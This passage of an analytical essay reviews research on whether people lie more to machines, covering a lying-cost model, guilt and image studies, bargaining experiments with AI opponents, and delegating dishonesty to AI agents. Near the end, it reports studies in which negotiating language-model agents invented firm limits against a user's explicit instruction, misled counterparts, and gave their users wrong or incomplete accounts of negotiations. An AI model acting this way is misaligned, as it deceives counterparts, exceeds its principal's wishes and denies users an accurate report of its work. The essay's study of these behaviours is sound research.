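Nobody could catch a liar in the Zurich coin tosses, so something besides fear of punishment must have made people more honest with the experimenter than with the machines. Economists describe two other restraints, the discomfort of lying and the discomfort of looking like a liar, which people weigh against the money they could gain.

### The lying-cost model

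*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combines data from 90 similar experiments using coins, dice or other private draws, with more than 44,000 participants from 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three quarters of what they could have gained by lying, and that share hardly changed when the stakes were hundreds of times higher.

To explain this, the three economists wrote down what a person gets out of a report as money minus two costs. In its simplest form:

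utility = *r* − *cL* − *θ*Λ(*r*)

The first term, *r*, is the money the report earns. In the second, *L* is 1 if the report is a lie and 0 if it is true, and *c* is the inner penalty for lying, which applies even if nobody suspects anything. The third term is the penalty for looking dishonest. Λ(*r*) is the share of people making that report who are lying, which is also how suspicious a sensible observer would be of it, and *θ* measures social image concern, meaning how much this person minds the suspicion. An honest person who rolled a six incurs this penalty too, because the observer can't tell true sixes from false ones.

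To illustrate their model, Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond used a die roll that pays 1 to 6 units, set *c* at 3 and let *θ* vary evenly across people from 0 to 12. The model predicts that nobody falsely reports a four or lower, and that about 15 percent of reported fives and about 37 percent of reported sixes are false. The predicted reports look much like those in the experiments.

Suppose two people each roll a one, and assume, only to show how the model works, that reporting to a machine halves how much they mind suspicion. The table shows the utility of telling the truth and of the two lies worth considering.

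| Report | *θ* = 8, to a person | *θ* = 4, to a machine | *θ* = 6, to a person | *θ* = 3, to a machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (the truth) | **1.00** | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Five | 0.80 | 1.40 | **1.10** | 1.55 |
| Six | 0.04 | **1.52** | 0.78 | **1.89** |

The more image-conscious of the two tells a person the truth but reports a six to the machine. The other reports a six to the machine but only a five to the person, because a six would look too suspicious. This resembles the results in Zurich, where people told small lies to the experimenter and larger ones to the machines.

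If everybody lied more, a reported six would become more suspicious, which would discourage some people from claiming one. The table leaves out this effect. When everyone's *θ* is halved and the model is solved again, the false share of sixes rises from 37 to about 48 percent, and the more image-conscious person reports a five instead. The share of all participants who lie rises from about 13 to about 20 percent.

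Lying doesn't rise further because reporting to a machine doesn't change *c*, the inner cost of lying. Someone who rolled a four would gain only 2 units by claiming a six, less than the inner cost of 3, so they would tell the truth even if they didn't care about their image. In Zurich, too, most people with a losing toss reported it truthfully on the form.

### Evidence for the image cost

Economists had often used a simpler model, in which only inner discomfort deters people from lying. Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond tested it at the University of Nottingham with 288 people, who each drew a number from 1 to 10 and was due that many pounds. In one version, participants drew a chip from an envelope and nobody else saw it. In the other, a computer made and recorded the draw, and participants took their own pound coins from an envelope on a desk they had chosen unsupervised. The experimenters could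 tell from the coins left behind that someone at a given desk had lied, but not who.

People overreported significantly less in the second version. Their own discomfort with lying was the same in both versions, so it can't explain the difference. Apparently people dislike being seen to lie, even by someone who will never learn their name.

Another of their experiments varied how believable a high report was. Participants drew a number that paid either a lot or a little. When the chance of drawing the high number rose from 10 to 60 percent, the share of people with a low draw who lied about it rose by almost 30 percentage points. By the same reasoning, a shopper's claim to have seen a mattress for less would look less suspicious, and so be easier to make, in a market where rivals often undercut each other.

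*Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018) found that more people told partial lies when the experimenter could not observe the true outcome. This makes sense if people tell partial lies to protect their reputation, since claiming a five instead of a six only helps a liar if the experimenter doesn't know the true number.

The model does not specify who counts as an observer, though. The researchers in Zurich eventually saw the forms too, so it is unclear why people would mind lying less when the lie goes through a form first. Researchers in marketing and psychology have proposed several explanations. Some suggest that people mind the lie itself less, and others that they worry less about looking dishonest.

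### Guilt

One proposal is that people expect to feel less guilty about cheating a machine. *AI increases unethical consumer behavior due to reduced anticipatory guilt* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports four studies in which people were more inclined to misbehave as customers with an AI system or a robot than with a human, and expected to feel less guilt about it. The team also tested whether people thought the machine less warm, less competent or worse at catching them, but none of these explained the result. In the model, less guilt means a smaller *c*.

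Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022) reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, based on three studies about imagined billing errors at a checkout. Participants said they were less willing to report an error when an AI agent or an ordinary self-service machine had made it than when a human cashier had, and lower guilt accounted for the difference.

In Giroux and colleagues' explanation, most people credit machines with some ability to plan and act but little ability to feel. They therefore treat dealing with a machine as a pure exchange, in which nobody owes anybody a kindness, and leaving its mistake uncorrected doesn't seem to break any rule, the way it would with a cashier.

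That account fits a billing error better than it fits haggling. A customer who says nothing about an error withholds a kindness and information but does not lie, whereas someone who invents a rival's price breaks a rule that also applies to pure exchanges. Guilt may also fall because the customer feels wronged. *Understanding the Impact of Algorithmic Discrimination on Unethical Consumer Behavior* (Sun, Pei and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which people who had experienced discrimination by an algorithm expected less guilt and were more inclined to cheat. The strength of the effect depended on how much they believed in retaliating for bad treatment.

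Bad treatment can reverse the usual pattern. *Robots with hearts* (Bhoumik, Fang and Igarashi, 2025) summarizes experiments by Liu and others set in restaurants and hotels. Customers who had been made welcome behaved worse toward a robot than toward a human, but those who had been excluded behaved worse toward the human, presumably because a snub from a robot feels less personal. A shopper might therefore have fewer scruples when haggling with a rude salesperson than with a polite bot.

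### Excuses, and the difference between servants and partners

People can also keep their moral standards but talk themselves out of applying them, for example by deciding that the company can afford it or that no real person is involved. Psychologists call this moral disengagement. Lei, Xie and Peng (2024) argue in *Unethical Consumer Behavior Following Artificial Intelligence Agent Encounters* that it depends on the role a company gives its AI agent. Across a field study and four scenario experiments, people were more likely to misbehave with an agent presented as a servant than with one presented as a partner, and moral disengagement explained the difference. The effect was weaker among people who consider being moral an important part of who they are, with agents that seemed more human, and when others could see what the customer was doing.

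These experiments compare one kind of AI agent with another, so they can explain why people cheat some bots more than others. They don't show that moral disengagement is why people cheat bots more than they cheat humans.

### The feeling of being judged

Espartel, Rohden and Araújo (2026), in *No one is watching*, emphasize the other deterrent to lying. They argue that people behave better in front of a human employee because the employee might think badly of them, and that an AI agent does not seem capable of thinking badly of people. One of their survey items asks whether the participant would be anxious about giving the service agent a bad impression. This anxiety is close to what people call losing face, and to *θ* in the economists' model.

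Their pilot study is the only one of the four that involves lying. Ninety-four people in Britain read about Sam, a traveler whose lost luggage was worth 500 pounds. The airline paid claims of up to 1,500 pounds without asking for proof, and participants estimated how much Sam would claim. The average estimate was 726 pounds when a human employee handled the claim and 807 pounds when the company's AI did. On average, then, participants expected Sam to exaggerate the loss by about 226 pounds to the human and 307 pounds to the AI.

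In the other three studies, participants imagined themselves buying a 1,000-pound laptop with a 10 percent coupon and asking for help in a chat, where either a human named Alex or a chatbot mistakenly gave them 30 percent off. They could report the mistake or keep quiet and save an extra 200 pounds. In the first of these studies, with 128 people, the average intention to keep the money was 5.41 out of 7 with the chatbot and 4.74 with Alex, a difference that was only just statistically significant. People felt less judged by the chatbot, and the difference was no longer significant after the researchers accounted for this.

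Alex and the chatbot differed in ways besides one being human. Alex apologized and replied personally, while the chatbot followed "its automated protocol". Alex, unlike the chatbot, might also get into trouble over a 200-pound mistake. Participants may have been returning a courtesy or protecting an employee, motives that have little to do with being judged.

Espartel and colleagues then varied whether the company was likely to notice, using 241 new participants. Feeling less judged mattered most for people who cared little about being moral and thought they would get away with it. The evidence for this combined effect is thin, because the confidence interval only just excludes zero. The study's reported averages are also more spread out than a seven-point scale allows, so either the figures or the description of the scale must be wrong.

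In the last study, half of the 196 participants first wrote about a time when they had worried about someone judging them, and the rest wrote about an ordinary day. This reminder of being judged did not make people feel more judged by the chatbot. Espartel and colleagues conclude that the feeling depends on whether the other party seems able to judge, and that a reminder can't create it. But the reminder didn't make people feel more judged by Alex either, so it may have been too weak.

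The article's abstract also presents the results as evidence against guilt as an explanation, although none of the studies reports measuring guilt. One study measured moral disengagement and found that it did not significantly explain the gap, but the estimate was imprecise. The three researchers later suggest that guilt may follow from feeling judged, which seems more plausible than treating the two as competing explanations. Someone who imagines Alex's disappointment will probably feel guilty because of it. If so, a human counterpart raises both costs in the economists' model, and surveys that measure only one of these feelings will tend to find that one.

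### Imagined choices and paid ones

Most of this evidence comes from people imagining what they would do. In the last laptop study, participants also chose between keeping the 200 pounds and reporting the mistake, though the choice was hypothetical and no real money was at stake. Their choices did not differ significantly between Alex and the chatbot, and the difference in stated intentions was no longer significant either. The study was not designed to detect a gap that small, so these results are only weak evidence against one.

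People can rate AI and human advisers quite differently and still act the same way when money is involved. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with a chatbot, another person or nobody. They rated the chatbots as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but their donations, which involved real money, were no different. The experiment did not test lying.

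The evidence for the gap therefore comes mainly from the paid experiments in Zurich and by Biener and Waeber, while the scenario studies are more useful for suggesting reasons for it. Those reasons mostly concern keeping quiet about a mistake, and people who would do that may still be unwilling to invent a competitor's price. Of the explanations offered, a weaker feeling of being judged fits the paid results best, because it would lead people to tell both more and bigger lies to a machine. Lower guilt would also lead to more lies, but it doesn't by itself explain why people who lie to a human so often stop short of the most profitable lie.

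### Why people also confess to machines

This appears to contradict the advice of researchers who study health interviews, who have often recommended machines as a way to get truthful answers. In a 2014 experiment by the psychologist Gale Lucas and colleagues, a virtual interviewer asked people health-screening questions. Those who believed it was automated were less afraid of disclosing things about themselves, and tried less to make a good impression, than those who believed a person was controlling it. Bhoumik and colleagues list later experiments by Kim and others in which people preferred to share sensitive information with an AI system because they thought it could not judge them.

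People worry less about their image when they talk to a machine, which can make them either more honest or less. For a patient who has about twenty drinks a week, telling a nurse the true number is embarrassing, and the only reward for saying eight is the nurse's good opinion. A machine has no good opinion to give, so the patient might as well say twenty. But if an insurer is asking and the premium depends on the answer, saying eight saves money, and the main deterrent apart from conscience is the risk of looking like a liar. That risk is smaller with a machine, so the patient is more likely to say eight to it than to a person.

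So whether people are more truthful with a machine should depend on whether concern for their image was pushing them to lie or to be honest. Taking away the human listener removes a reason to lie when the truth is embarrassing and a lie earns nothing, but it removes a reason to be honest when a lie earns money. Haggling and refund claims are clearly like the insurer's case, where a lie earns money. The health service chatbots that sort patients on waiting lists are a harder case, because a patient might admit an embarrassing symptom to one and also exaggerate it to move up the list.

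A 2025 experiment complicates the claim about disclosure. Dolan (2025) reports in *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* that 22 adults each chatted with two identical chatbots, one introduced as "Chatbot D12" and the other as a human research assistant called Sam. People wrote longer answers to Sam and found the conversation more comforting. Guy Laban, one of the researchers, says that in earlier work people also disclosed more to a human than to a robot or chatbot at a first meeting.

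This conflict is smaller than it seems. The questions were about work, health, social life and personal goals, which most people can discuss without much embarrassment, and the researchers measured how much people wrote, not whether it was true. Someone may chat at length with Sam about a career plan and still prefer to tell D12 about a drinking problem. The study had only 22 participants, so the result needs repeating, but it is evidence against any general claim that people open up more to machines.

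Most participants in the study suspected that both Sam and D12 were chatbots, yet treated them differently. A name and an introduction may trigger social habits even in people who don't believe them. If they also triggered people's concern about their image, a bot could make people more honest without convincing them it was human.

### What might make people more honest with a bot

The evidence is mixed on the obvious remedy, which is to make the machine seem more human. In scenario studies, Kim and colleagues found that humanlike features reduced misconduct, and Giroux and colleagues found that people were more willing to report an error the more humanlike they considered the machine. In the paid experiments, however, a recorded human voice in Zurich did little better than a silent form, and signs of agency in Biener and Waeber's chatbot did not help either.

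A humanlike voice may do little to make callers feel judged, because a recording can't hesitate at an unlikely score or remember it afterward. If feeling judged is what keeps people honest, a skeptical follow-up question in plain text might reduce lying more than a warm voice would.

Making an agent seem more competent may not, by itself, lead people to treat it more honestly. Kim and colleagues found that differences in how competent the agent seemed did not explain why people behaved worse toward machines. People can think an agent is extremely capable and still not see it as someone whose opinion matters.

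Presenting the bot as a partner instead of a servant is inexpensive, and Lei and colleagues found that it reduced misconduct, but it has drawbacks for the company. According to *Falling out with AI-buddies* (2025), a partner relationship can have undesirable effects after the service fails, although drawing attention to the AI's ability to learn reduces them. The partner role also fits poorly with haggling, because the mattress company's bot is there to get the company a good price, and a customer who notices this may not feel much like its partner.

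Espartel and colleagues recommend that companies add human oversight, keep auditable records, or have a person share the work with the AI. They did not test these measures, but the earlier experiments give some idea of what to expect. People in Zurich lied on a form that researchers would see but could not check. In Nottingham the experimenters could check, and people lied less even though nobody could link the lies to their names. So having a shop employee read the chats afterward may achieve little unless the employee can also find out what the rival really charges.

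## Deception and fairness when the other bargainer is an AI

To test the second premise, that people lie more to machines when they bargain, an experiment must give people something to lie about and pair them with either a person or an AI.

### Counting lies in a negotiation

Jahan and Mell (2025), in *Decoding Negotiation Dynamics*, counted lies directly. Their participants, American adults recruited online, bargained over record crates, antique lamps, art deco paintings and cuckoo clocks with an opponent that appeared as an animated figure. The researchers told some participants that the opponent was human and others that it was an AI, but everyone faced the same scripted program. The results cover the 82 people who passed checks on, among other things, whether they understood which kind of opponent they were supposedly facing.

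The experiment ran on IAGO, an online platform where each side knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other side. An earlier study on the same platform, *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality* (Jahan and Mell, 2024), counted two things as lies, and this experiment presumably did the same. One is misstating which items you value. Someone who mainly wants the lamps can pretend to want the clocks, then appear to make a sacrifice by giving them up. The other is falsely claiming to have an alternative deal, like the mattress buyer who invents a rival's price.

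Whether participants thought their opponent was a human or an AI had no significant effect on lying (*p* = .597). Participants did notice the label, since those who believed they were facing a human reported feeling more engaged.

The sample was too small to rule out a substantial effect, however. The published percentages imply that about 20 of the 82 people lied, or 24 percent. If about 41 people faced each kind of opponent, the standard error, which is the typical size of a difference in lying rates due to luck alone, is:

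√(2 × 0.244 × 0.756 / 41) ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points

The experiment had an 80 percent chance of producing a statistically significant result only if the true difference was at least about 27 percentage points, or 2.8 standard errors. People could have told twice as many lies to an AI as to a human, and the experiment would probably not have detected the difference.

Judging by their test statistic, Jahan and Mell measured a gap of about 5 points in the share of people who lied, but they do not report which opponent people lied to more. The margin of error is about 19 points, so the result is compatible with no difference and with a gap as large as the 16 points found in Zurich. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the Zurich gap is a difference in cheating rates. An experiment of this size would miss a true gap of 16 points about six times out of ten.

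The design might also understate a difference. IAGO users pick their messages from a list of prewritten phrases, so the supposed human never said anything a program couldn't have said. Biener and Waeber found that people were more honest with a human who showed signs of thinking independently, and this opponent showed few. Counting both kinds of lie together may also hide a difference. Bargainers widely accept bluffing about what one wants, so people might bluff humans and machines equally, but they might find it easier to tell a machine about a deal that doesn't exist.

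### Who turned off the camera

The same participants could choose whether to share their facial expressions by webcam, which they thought would make their animated figure smile or frown when they did. Of the 28 people who declined, 39.3 percent lied, compared with 16.7 percent of the 54 who agreed. The difference was statistically significant and larger than the gap between the two labels. Those who declined also scored higher, averaging 25.5 points against 20.9, and lying accounted for part of this advantage.

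As in the second Zurich experiment, participants made the choice themselves, and those who already planned to lie may have preferred to hide their faces. The result fits the idea that people lie less when somebody can see them, but only an experiment that assigned cameras at random could show whether hiding makes people lie more. The opponent could not have reacted to anyone's expression, because the webcam feature was fake and transmitted nothing.

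If hiding one's face encourages lying, part of what seems to be an effect of bots may come from text chat, since a customer typing to a human employee is just as invisible as one typing to a bot. A shop that replaced its counter staff with a chatbot would be hiding customers' faces and removing the human employee at the same time.

### How a tough opponent changes people's tactics

How an AI agent bargains may matter, as well as the fact that it is an AI. In *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020) listed 17 negotiation tactics and asked people how willing they would be to let an agent use each one on their behalf, from 1 ("I would never authorize this") to 7 ("I would certainly authorize this"). The tactics included making extreme opening demands, misrepresenting one's interests, withholding information and displaying anger or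 sympathy.

In all three of their studies, people rated withholding information at about 5 and misrepresentation at between 3.5 and 3.8, so they distinguished between keeping quiet and lying, as is conventional in bargaining. In the largest study, with 741 people, more experienced negotiators were more willing to use deception, though the correlation was weak.

In the third study, 190 people rated the tactics, negotiated for ten minutes with an agent that they thought represented another participant, and then rated the tactics again. Some faced a tough agent that opened by demanding nearly all of the 20 items on offer and made concessions only gradually, while others faced a fair agent that proposed even splits. The researchers also made some agents polite and others rude. When a user sent the scripted complaint "Your offer sucks!", the rude version of the fair agent replied "Well, so does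 your face!" None of the agents lied or withheld information.

*Welcome to the Real World* (Mell, Lucas and Gratch, 2018) had already reported the same experiment, with separate figures for misrepresentation. The table shows average willingness before and after the negotiation. The second row combines misrepresentation, withholding information and displays of negative emotion.

| Tactics | Tough agent: before | Tough agent: after | Fair agent: before | Fair agent: after |
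|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation | 3.63 | 4.09 | 3.96 | 3.84 |
| All deceptive tactics | 4.10 | 4.32 | 4.30 | 3.99 |

People became more willing to deceive after facing a tough agent and less willing after facing a fair one, and the difference between these changes was statistically significant in both rows. Rudeness made no significant difference. Mell and colleagues suggest that people responded to hard bargaining in kind, without distinguishing between a tough offer and a lie. Resentment at earning fewer points did not explain the result.

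This is weaker evidence than it first appears that toughness leads to deception. For deceptive tactics as a whole, the rise after facing a tough agent was not significant by itself (*p* = .16), but the fall after facing a fair one was (*p* = .03). The two groups also started at different levels despite random assignment. On misrepresentation, the people assigned a tough agent scored 0.33 points lower than the other group before bargaining and 0.25 points higher afterward, so the starting gap accounts for more than half of the difference in their changes. People whose first answers are unusually high or low tend to move back toward the average when asked again. The final gap of 0.25 points is well within the margin of error.

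The experiment also had no human opponents, so it can't show whether a tough AI has a different effect from a tough person. And the ratings concern what people would have an agent do for them, which may differ from what they would do themselves. Still, a shop that programs its bot to concede as little as possible may be encouraging customers to make things up.

### Smaller offers to machines

Several larger or more carefully controlled experiments measure how generous people are to machines, not whether they lie to them.

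In the bargaining game that Fu and colleagues used, the first player proposes a division of 100 points. If the second player refuses, they make a counterproposal, and if the first player refuses that, the first player makes a final proposal. If the final proposal is refused, both get nothing. Each extra round multiplies the points the first player would receive by 0.6 and the points the second player would receive by 0.4.

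Working backward shows what two purely selfish players would do. In the last stage, the second player would accept almost nothing, so the first could take nearly all 100 points, worth 100 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 after two delays. To avoid reaching that stage, the second player would have to offer the first 60 points, worth 60 × 0.6 = 36 after one delay, and would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. The first player can therefore open by offering 16 points, and the second has no financial reason to refuse.

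The 78 participants offered far more than that. Each played ten rounds, either against other participants or against GPT-5.4. In one version of the game with the AI, the AI's points were worth nothing to anyone. In another, each participant had a 50 percent chance of being paid based on the points an AI had earned against someone else, so points given to the AI could become another person's money.

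| | Human opponent | AI, points worthless | AI, points might pay a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Even splits offered, out of 130 | 27 | 9 | 11 |
| Offers below 50 accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |

People offered the AI about 3.5 points less than they offered each other, a small difference compared with the selfish offer of 16. They may have raised their offers only to stop GPT-5.4 from refusing, so the small difference doesn't show that they cared about being fair to it.

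The average offer was no higher when the AI's points might pay a person, but participants were more willing to accept less than half. They refused 18 of 129 such offers when the AI's points were worthless and 3 of 126 when the points might pay a person. Refusing a low offer punishes the AI, but in the second case it could also cost someone money. In that version, participants' own points counted toward their pay only half of the time, so they had less to gain from accepting. Concern for the other person is therefore a more plausible explanation than greed.

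The finding still needs to be replicated. Each version had only 26 participants, who each made several decisions, so a few stubborn people could have produced many of the 18 refusals. Fu and colleagues also left participants to infer from the payment rule that the AI's points might pay someone else. Many said afterward that the rule had not affected their decisions much.

An AI opponent may also behave differently from a human one, which complicates comparisons. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) avoided this problem by having people play every part. Its 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to divide 12 points, and any two players could make a deal that left the third with nothing. The screen labeled each opponent "Human" or "AI", and players did not know which label the others saw for them.

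In groups with both labels, players labeled AI earned about 18 percent less than those labeled human, roughly 73 pence a round compared with 88. Other players left them out of deals somewhat more often, but most of the gap came from receiving less in the deals they joined. Players labeled human who faced one opponent of each kind opened by offering 3.3 points to the human and 2.4 to the supposed AI. Players labeled AI, who didn't know they had that label, showed almost the same bias.

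The gap was 15 pence a round in groups that read that the AI players were acting on behalf of humans, and 16 pence in groups that read that they were acting independently. The researchers found little sign of a benefit from having a human principal, but they could not quite rule out a modest one.

The human-beneficiary effect that Fu and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict this, because a human beneficiary only made their participants less willing to refuse a deal and didn't lead them to make larger offers. In both experiments, knowing that a person was behind the AI raised opening offers little or not at all. The beneficiary in the first experiment was also another participant, whose pay could change under a stated rule. A human whom an AI merely represents may seem more remote, and the owner of a mattress company probably seems even more so.

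### Promises made to AI partners

Experiments in which players exchange messages come closer to measuring honesty, because researchers can compare what people promise with what they do. A broken promise is not always a lie, since the person may have meant it when they made it. But when people choose immediately after the conversation, it seems less likely that most of those who broke their promises had simply changed their minds.

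Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, had 1,152 people play the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each can earn more by defecting. Participants had a new partner each round and exchanged messages twice before choosing whether to cooperate. They always knew whether their partner was a human or a machine. The machines were language-model agents of three types: cooperative agents tried to help the participant, selfish agents looked after themselves, and fair agents balanced their own interest against the common one.

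People generally broke their promises to cooperate more often with the agents than with other people. This is the clearest evidence in these experiments for something like the second premise, since participants told a machine one thing and did another for gain. They kept their word most often with fair agents. Compared with that group, the reported effect sizes suggest that they broke promises up to 12 percentage points more often with cooperative agents and up to 24 points more often with selfish ones.

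Breaking a promise to a selfish agent may be self-defense, since these agents often broke their own promises and anyone who expected that would lose by cooperating. That excuse doesn't apply to the cooperative agents, which consistently kept their promises. Participants met a new partner in every round, but always one of the same type, so they could learn that cooperative agents were safe to exploit. Fair agents occasionally broke promises, which may have made them seem less easy to exploit.

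People cooperated with fair agents about as often as with humans, even though they generally broke more promises to agents. This is possible partly because they reached agreements with fair agents more often. Studies that measure only cooperation would therefore miss the difference in honesty.

*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) found no such penalty for machines in a longer game. Its 234 participants played repeated prisoner's dilemmas, each with an 80 percent chance of continuing after every round, against either GPT-5.2 or another participant. Without chat, people cooperated with the AI in 49 percent of rounds. A single conversation before the game raised this to 84 percent. When they could chat before every round, they cooperated in about 85 percent of rounds with the AI and 76 percent with a human. That difference was marginally statistically significant and had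 shrunk to 3 points by the last three games.

The two researchers also report that players kept promises to cooperate in 94 to 98 percent of cases. This figure covers conditional promises, such as offering to cooperate for as long as the partner does, and it combines statements by participants with statements by the AI. The reported shares imply that participants made only about 33 of the roughly 960 promises and GPT-5.2 made the rest, so the figure mostly shows how often the AI kept its word and is weak evidence that people are honest with machines.

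Participants often made simpler commitments to the AI, and the high rate of cooperation suggests that they honored most of them. But the repeated game also gave them a reason to be honest. Each player earned 30 points from mutual cooperation and 17 from mutual defection, while a player who betrayed a cooperating partner earned 37. Betrayal therefore gained a player 7 points once. If the partner then stopped cooperating for good, the player lost 13 points in every later round, or about 52 points over the four further rounds expected on average. Participants in the experiment by Wang and colleagues had a new partner every time and risked no such retaliation.

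This probably explains much of the disagreement between the two experiments, and it suggests that shoppers would be more honest with bots that remembered them. A supplier that renegotiates with Walmart's system every year is playing something like the repeated game, and could lose future business if it broke its word. Someone who buys one mattress in ten years is closer to a player who meets a new partner in every round.

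### Whether people lie more to machines when they bargain

The second premise is plausible but not established. Jahan and Mell found no significant effect, but their sample was too small to rule out a large one. Wang and colleagues observed a higher rate of broken promises, but in a game where players could not haggle over prices or invent rival offers.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the answer to depend on the lie. In the model from *Preferences for Truth-telling*, people dislike looking dishonest, and presumably they mind this less when facing a machine. But a buyer who tells a salesperson that 800 pounds is the limit doesn't look especially dishonest, because salespeople hear this all the time. Buyers would be only slightly less embarrassed to say it to a bot, so they may bluff about their limits to both at similar rates. Inventing a rival's price breaks the usual rules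 of haggling, and a salesperson who sees through it may well think less of the buyer, so a machine should make the most difference to this kind of lie.

An experiment could test this by having people type freely to either a bot or a person who is clearly present. It would count bluffs and invented facts separately. If about a quarter of people lied, as in the study by Jahan and Mell, detecting a 16-point difference in lying rates between the two groups would take roughly 110 people per group. Detecting an 8-point difference would take about 450 per group.

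## Having an agent do the lying

A shopper can send an AI agent to haggle over a mattress. The shopper types "get me the best price you can", and the agent tells the shop that a rival is charging 850 pounds. There may be no such rival. A human seller might believe the claim and lower the price, even though the shopper has said nothing false.

In the exchanges discussed so far, people lied to machines. When people delegate by having an agent report or bargain for them, the agent tells the lie, possibly to another person. Delegation could therefore increase deception between people even if dealing with machines never changed how anyone behaves in person.

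### Where responsibility becomes unclear

The principal first sets a goal and hands over some power. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that bargain for private users, lists what a user gives an agent in a refund dispute or a bicycle sale: authority to bind the user, private information and a stake in the outcome. It also lists an agent's duties under American agency law, including loyalty to the principal, staying within its authority and keeping the principal's secrets. These duties protect the principal, not the other party.

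The agent then chooses the words, and may choose ones the principal never wanted. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, ran 11,200 negotiations between agents built on eight recent models, with another model playing the user. Agents that could consult their user presented a flexible preference as a fixed limit in 17 percent of negotiations, compared with 3 percent for agents that had only written instructions. Bargainers accept this sort of bluff from each other, but one simulated user ruled it out, explaining that a figure was a goal and not a firm limit and warning the agent against making up a firmer one. The agent still told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable".

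Finally, a principal can profit from a lie without learning of it, because the counterpart acts on what the agent wrote. The simulated users could not see the messages between the agents, and in about 13 percent of negotiations their own agent gave them a wrong or incomplete account of what happened.

In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Tempted to cheat?*, the behavioral scientist Nils Köbis divides responsibility among users who encourage misconduct, developers who leave out safeguards, and interfaces that invite vague orders. His colleague Zoe Rahwan adds that one can't tell from a log containing the instruction "maximize my profit" whether the user meant it innocently. Prosecution could also be difficult, because the English fraud offense requires a person to know that a representation is, or might be, untrue. That would be hard to prove about someone who only asked for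 the best price.

### Die rolls reported through a machine

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants. In the first main study, 597 people in the United States watched ten die rolls on a screen and earned 1 cent for every point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes paid 60.

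Some participants reported the rolls themselves. The rest had a simple algorithm report them and instructed it in one of three ways. Some wrote a rule for each outcome, such as reporting a six whenever the die showed a one. Others chose whether the algorithm would learn from example reports that were honest, somewhat inflated or all sixes. Others set a dial with seven positions, running from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study with 801 people made delegation optional, and about half of those who could delegate did so, regardless of how they had to give instructions. Its results were nearly the same as those of the first study.

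| Who or what reported | Honest participants | Participants who cheated or asked for cheating |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 95% | 5% |
| Algorithm following explicit rules | about 75% | about 25% |
| Algorithm trained on chosen examples | about 50% | 49–52% |
| Algorithm given a goal | about 15% | 84–88% |

The high honesty in the first row is probably due in part to the screen. The researchers knew every roll, so they could identify individual liars, which was impossible in Zurich.

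The last row needs more caution because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest, so random choices would have produced 14 percent honesty, about what the researchers found. People didn't choose at random, though. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues used the same dial in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, and 31 percent of their participants chose maximum profit. Participants earned 51 pence on average, when honesty paid 35 and the maximum was 60, so they took about 64 percent of the possible gain from cheating. In the 90 experiments that Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond combined, people reporting for themselves took only about a quarter of the possible gain.

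Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they compared the amounts reported instead of counting honest participants. The increase in cheating is therefore real, though 84 to 88 percent may overstate how many people set out to cheat.

### Why vaguer instructions produced more cheating

People who write a rule to report every roll of one as a six can hardly avoid noticing that they are ordering a lie, but those who turn a dial toward profit can tell themselves that they asked for money and left the method to the machine. Köbis and colleagues argue that this makes cheating easier on the conscience, partly because people don't have to see themselves as dishonest. Rahwan compares turning the dial to asking someone to "minimize my tax burden" and looking the other way, instead of telling them exactly how to lie on the form.

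This cover doesn't seem to depend on not knowing what the machine will do. Engelmann and colleagues let half of 788 participants preview the reports that each setting would produce. Those with the preview used it, trying an average of 7.5 settings compared with 2.8 in the other half, but their final choices were no more honest.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When the ends of the dial were labeled "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the share choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31 to 20 percent, and the share choosing the honest one rose from 11 to 30 percent. Delegating seems to give people cover mainly because they can describe the request in innocent terms.

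A more charitable explanation is that some participants may not have thought they were doing anything wrong, since "maximize profit" may sound like something the researchers allow in a paid experiment. The new labels would have changed these participants' minds as well as taking away other participants' excuse, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. In haggling, "get me the best price" sounds even more innocent than "maximize profit" does in an experiment.

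Vague instructions can't explain all the cheating, however. Explicit rules left no doubt about what the algorithm would do, yet about 25 percent of participants used them to cheat, five times the share who cheated when reporting the numbers themselves. Köbis and colleagues had not expected this. Perhaps writing one rule in advance feels less like lying than entering a series of false numbers.

People can also get a dishonest result by choosing an agent that is likely to lie. In a supplementary study, Köbis and colleagues showed participants several agents' past reports, and they preferred the dishonest agents. They were more willing to choose a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an older experiment by Hamman and others in which people tended to pick human agents who would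 give away the least money. As its title indicates, delegation can also make people more cooperative, but that is separate from whether it makes them more honest.

### Dishonest orders to people and to language models

Most users instruct an AI agent in ordinary language, as they would a person. Köbis and colleagues therefore had 390 people write instructions for reporting die rolls, one set for a human agent and one for a language model. About a quarter of the instructions were meant to request cheating, according to the people who wrote them. The study found no clear evidence that people asked the model to cheat more than they asked the human.

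In a tax task, 695 participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35 percent of it in tax, which went to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted a human agent to declare 85.0 percent of their income and a machine to declare slightly less, 82.9 percent.

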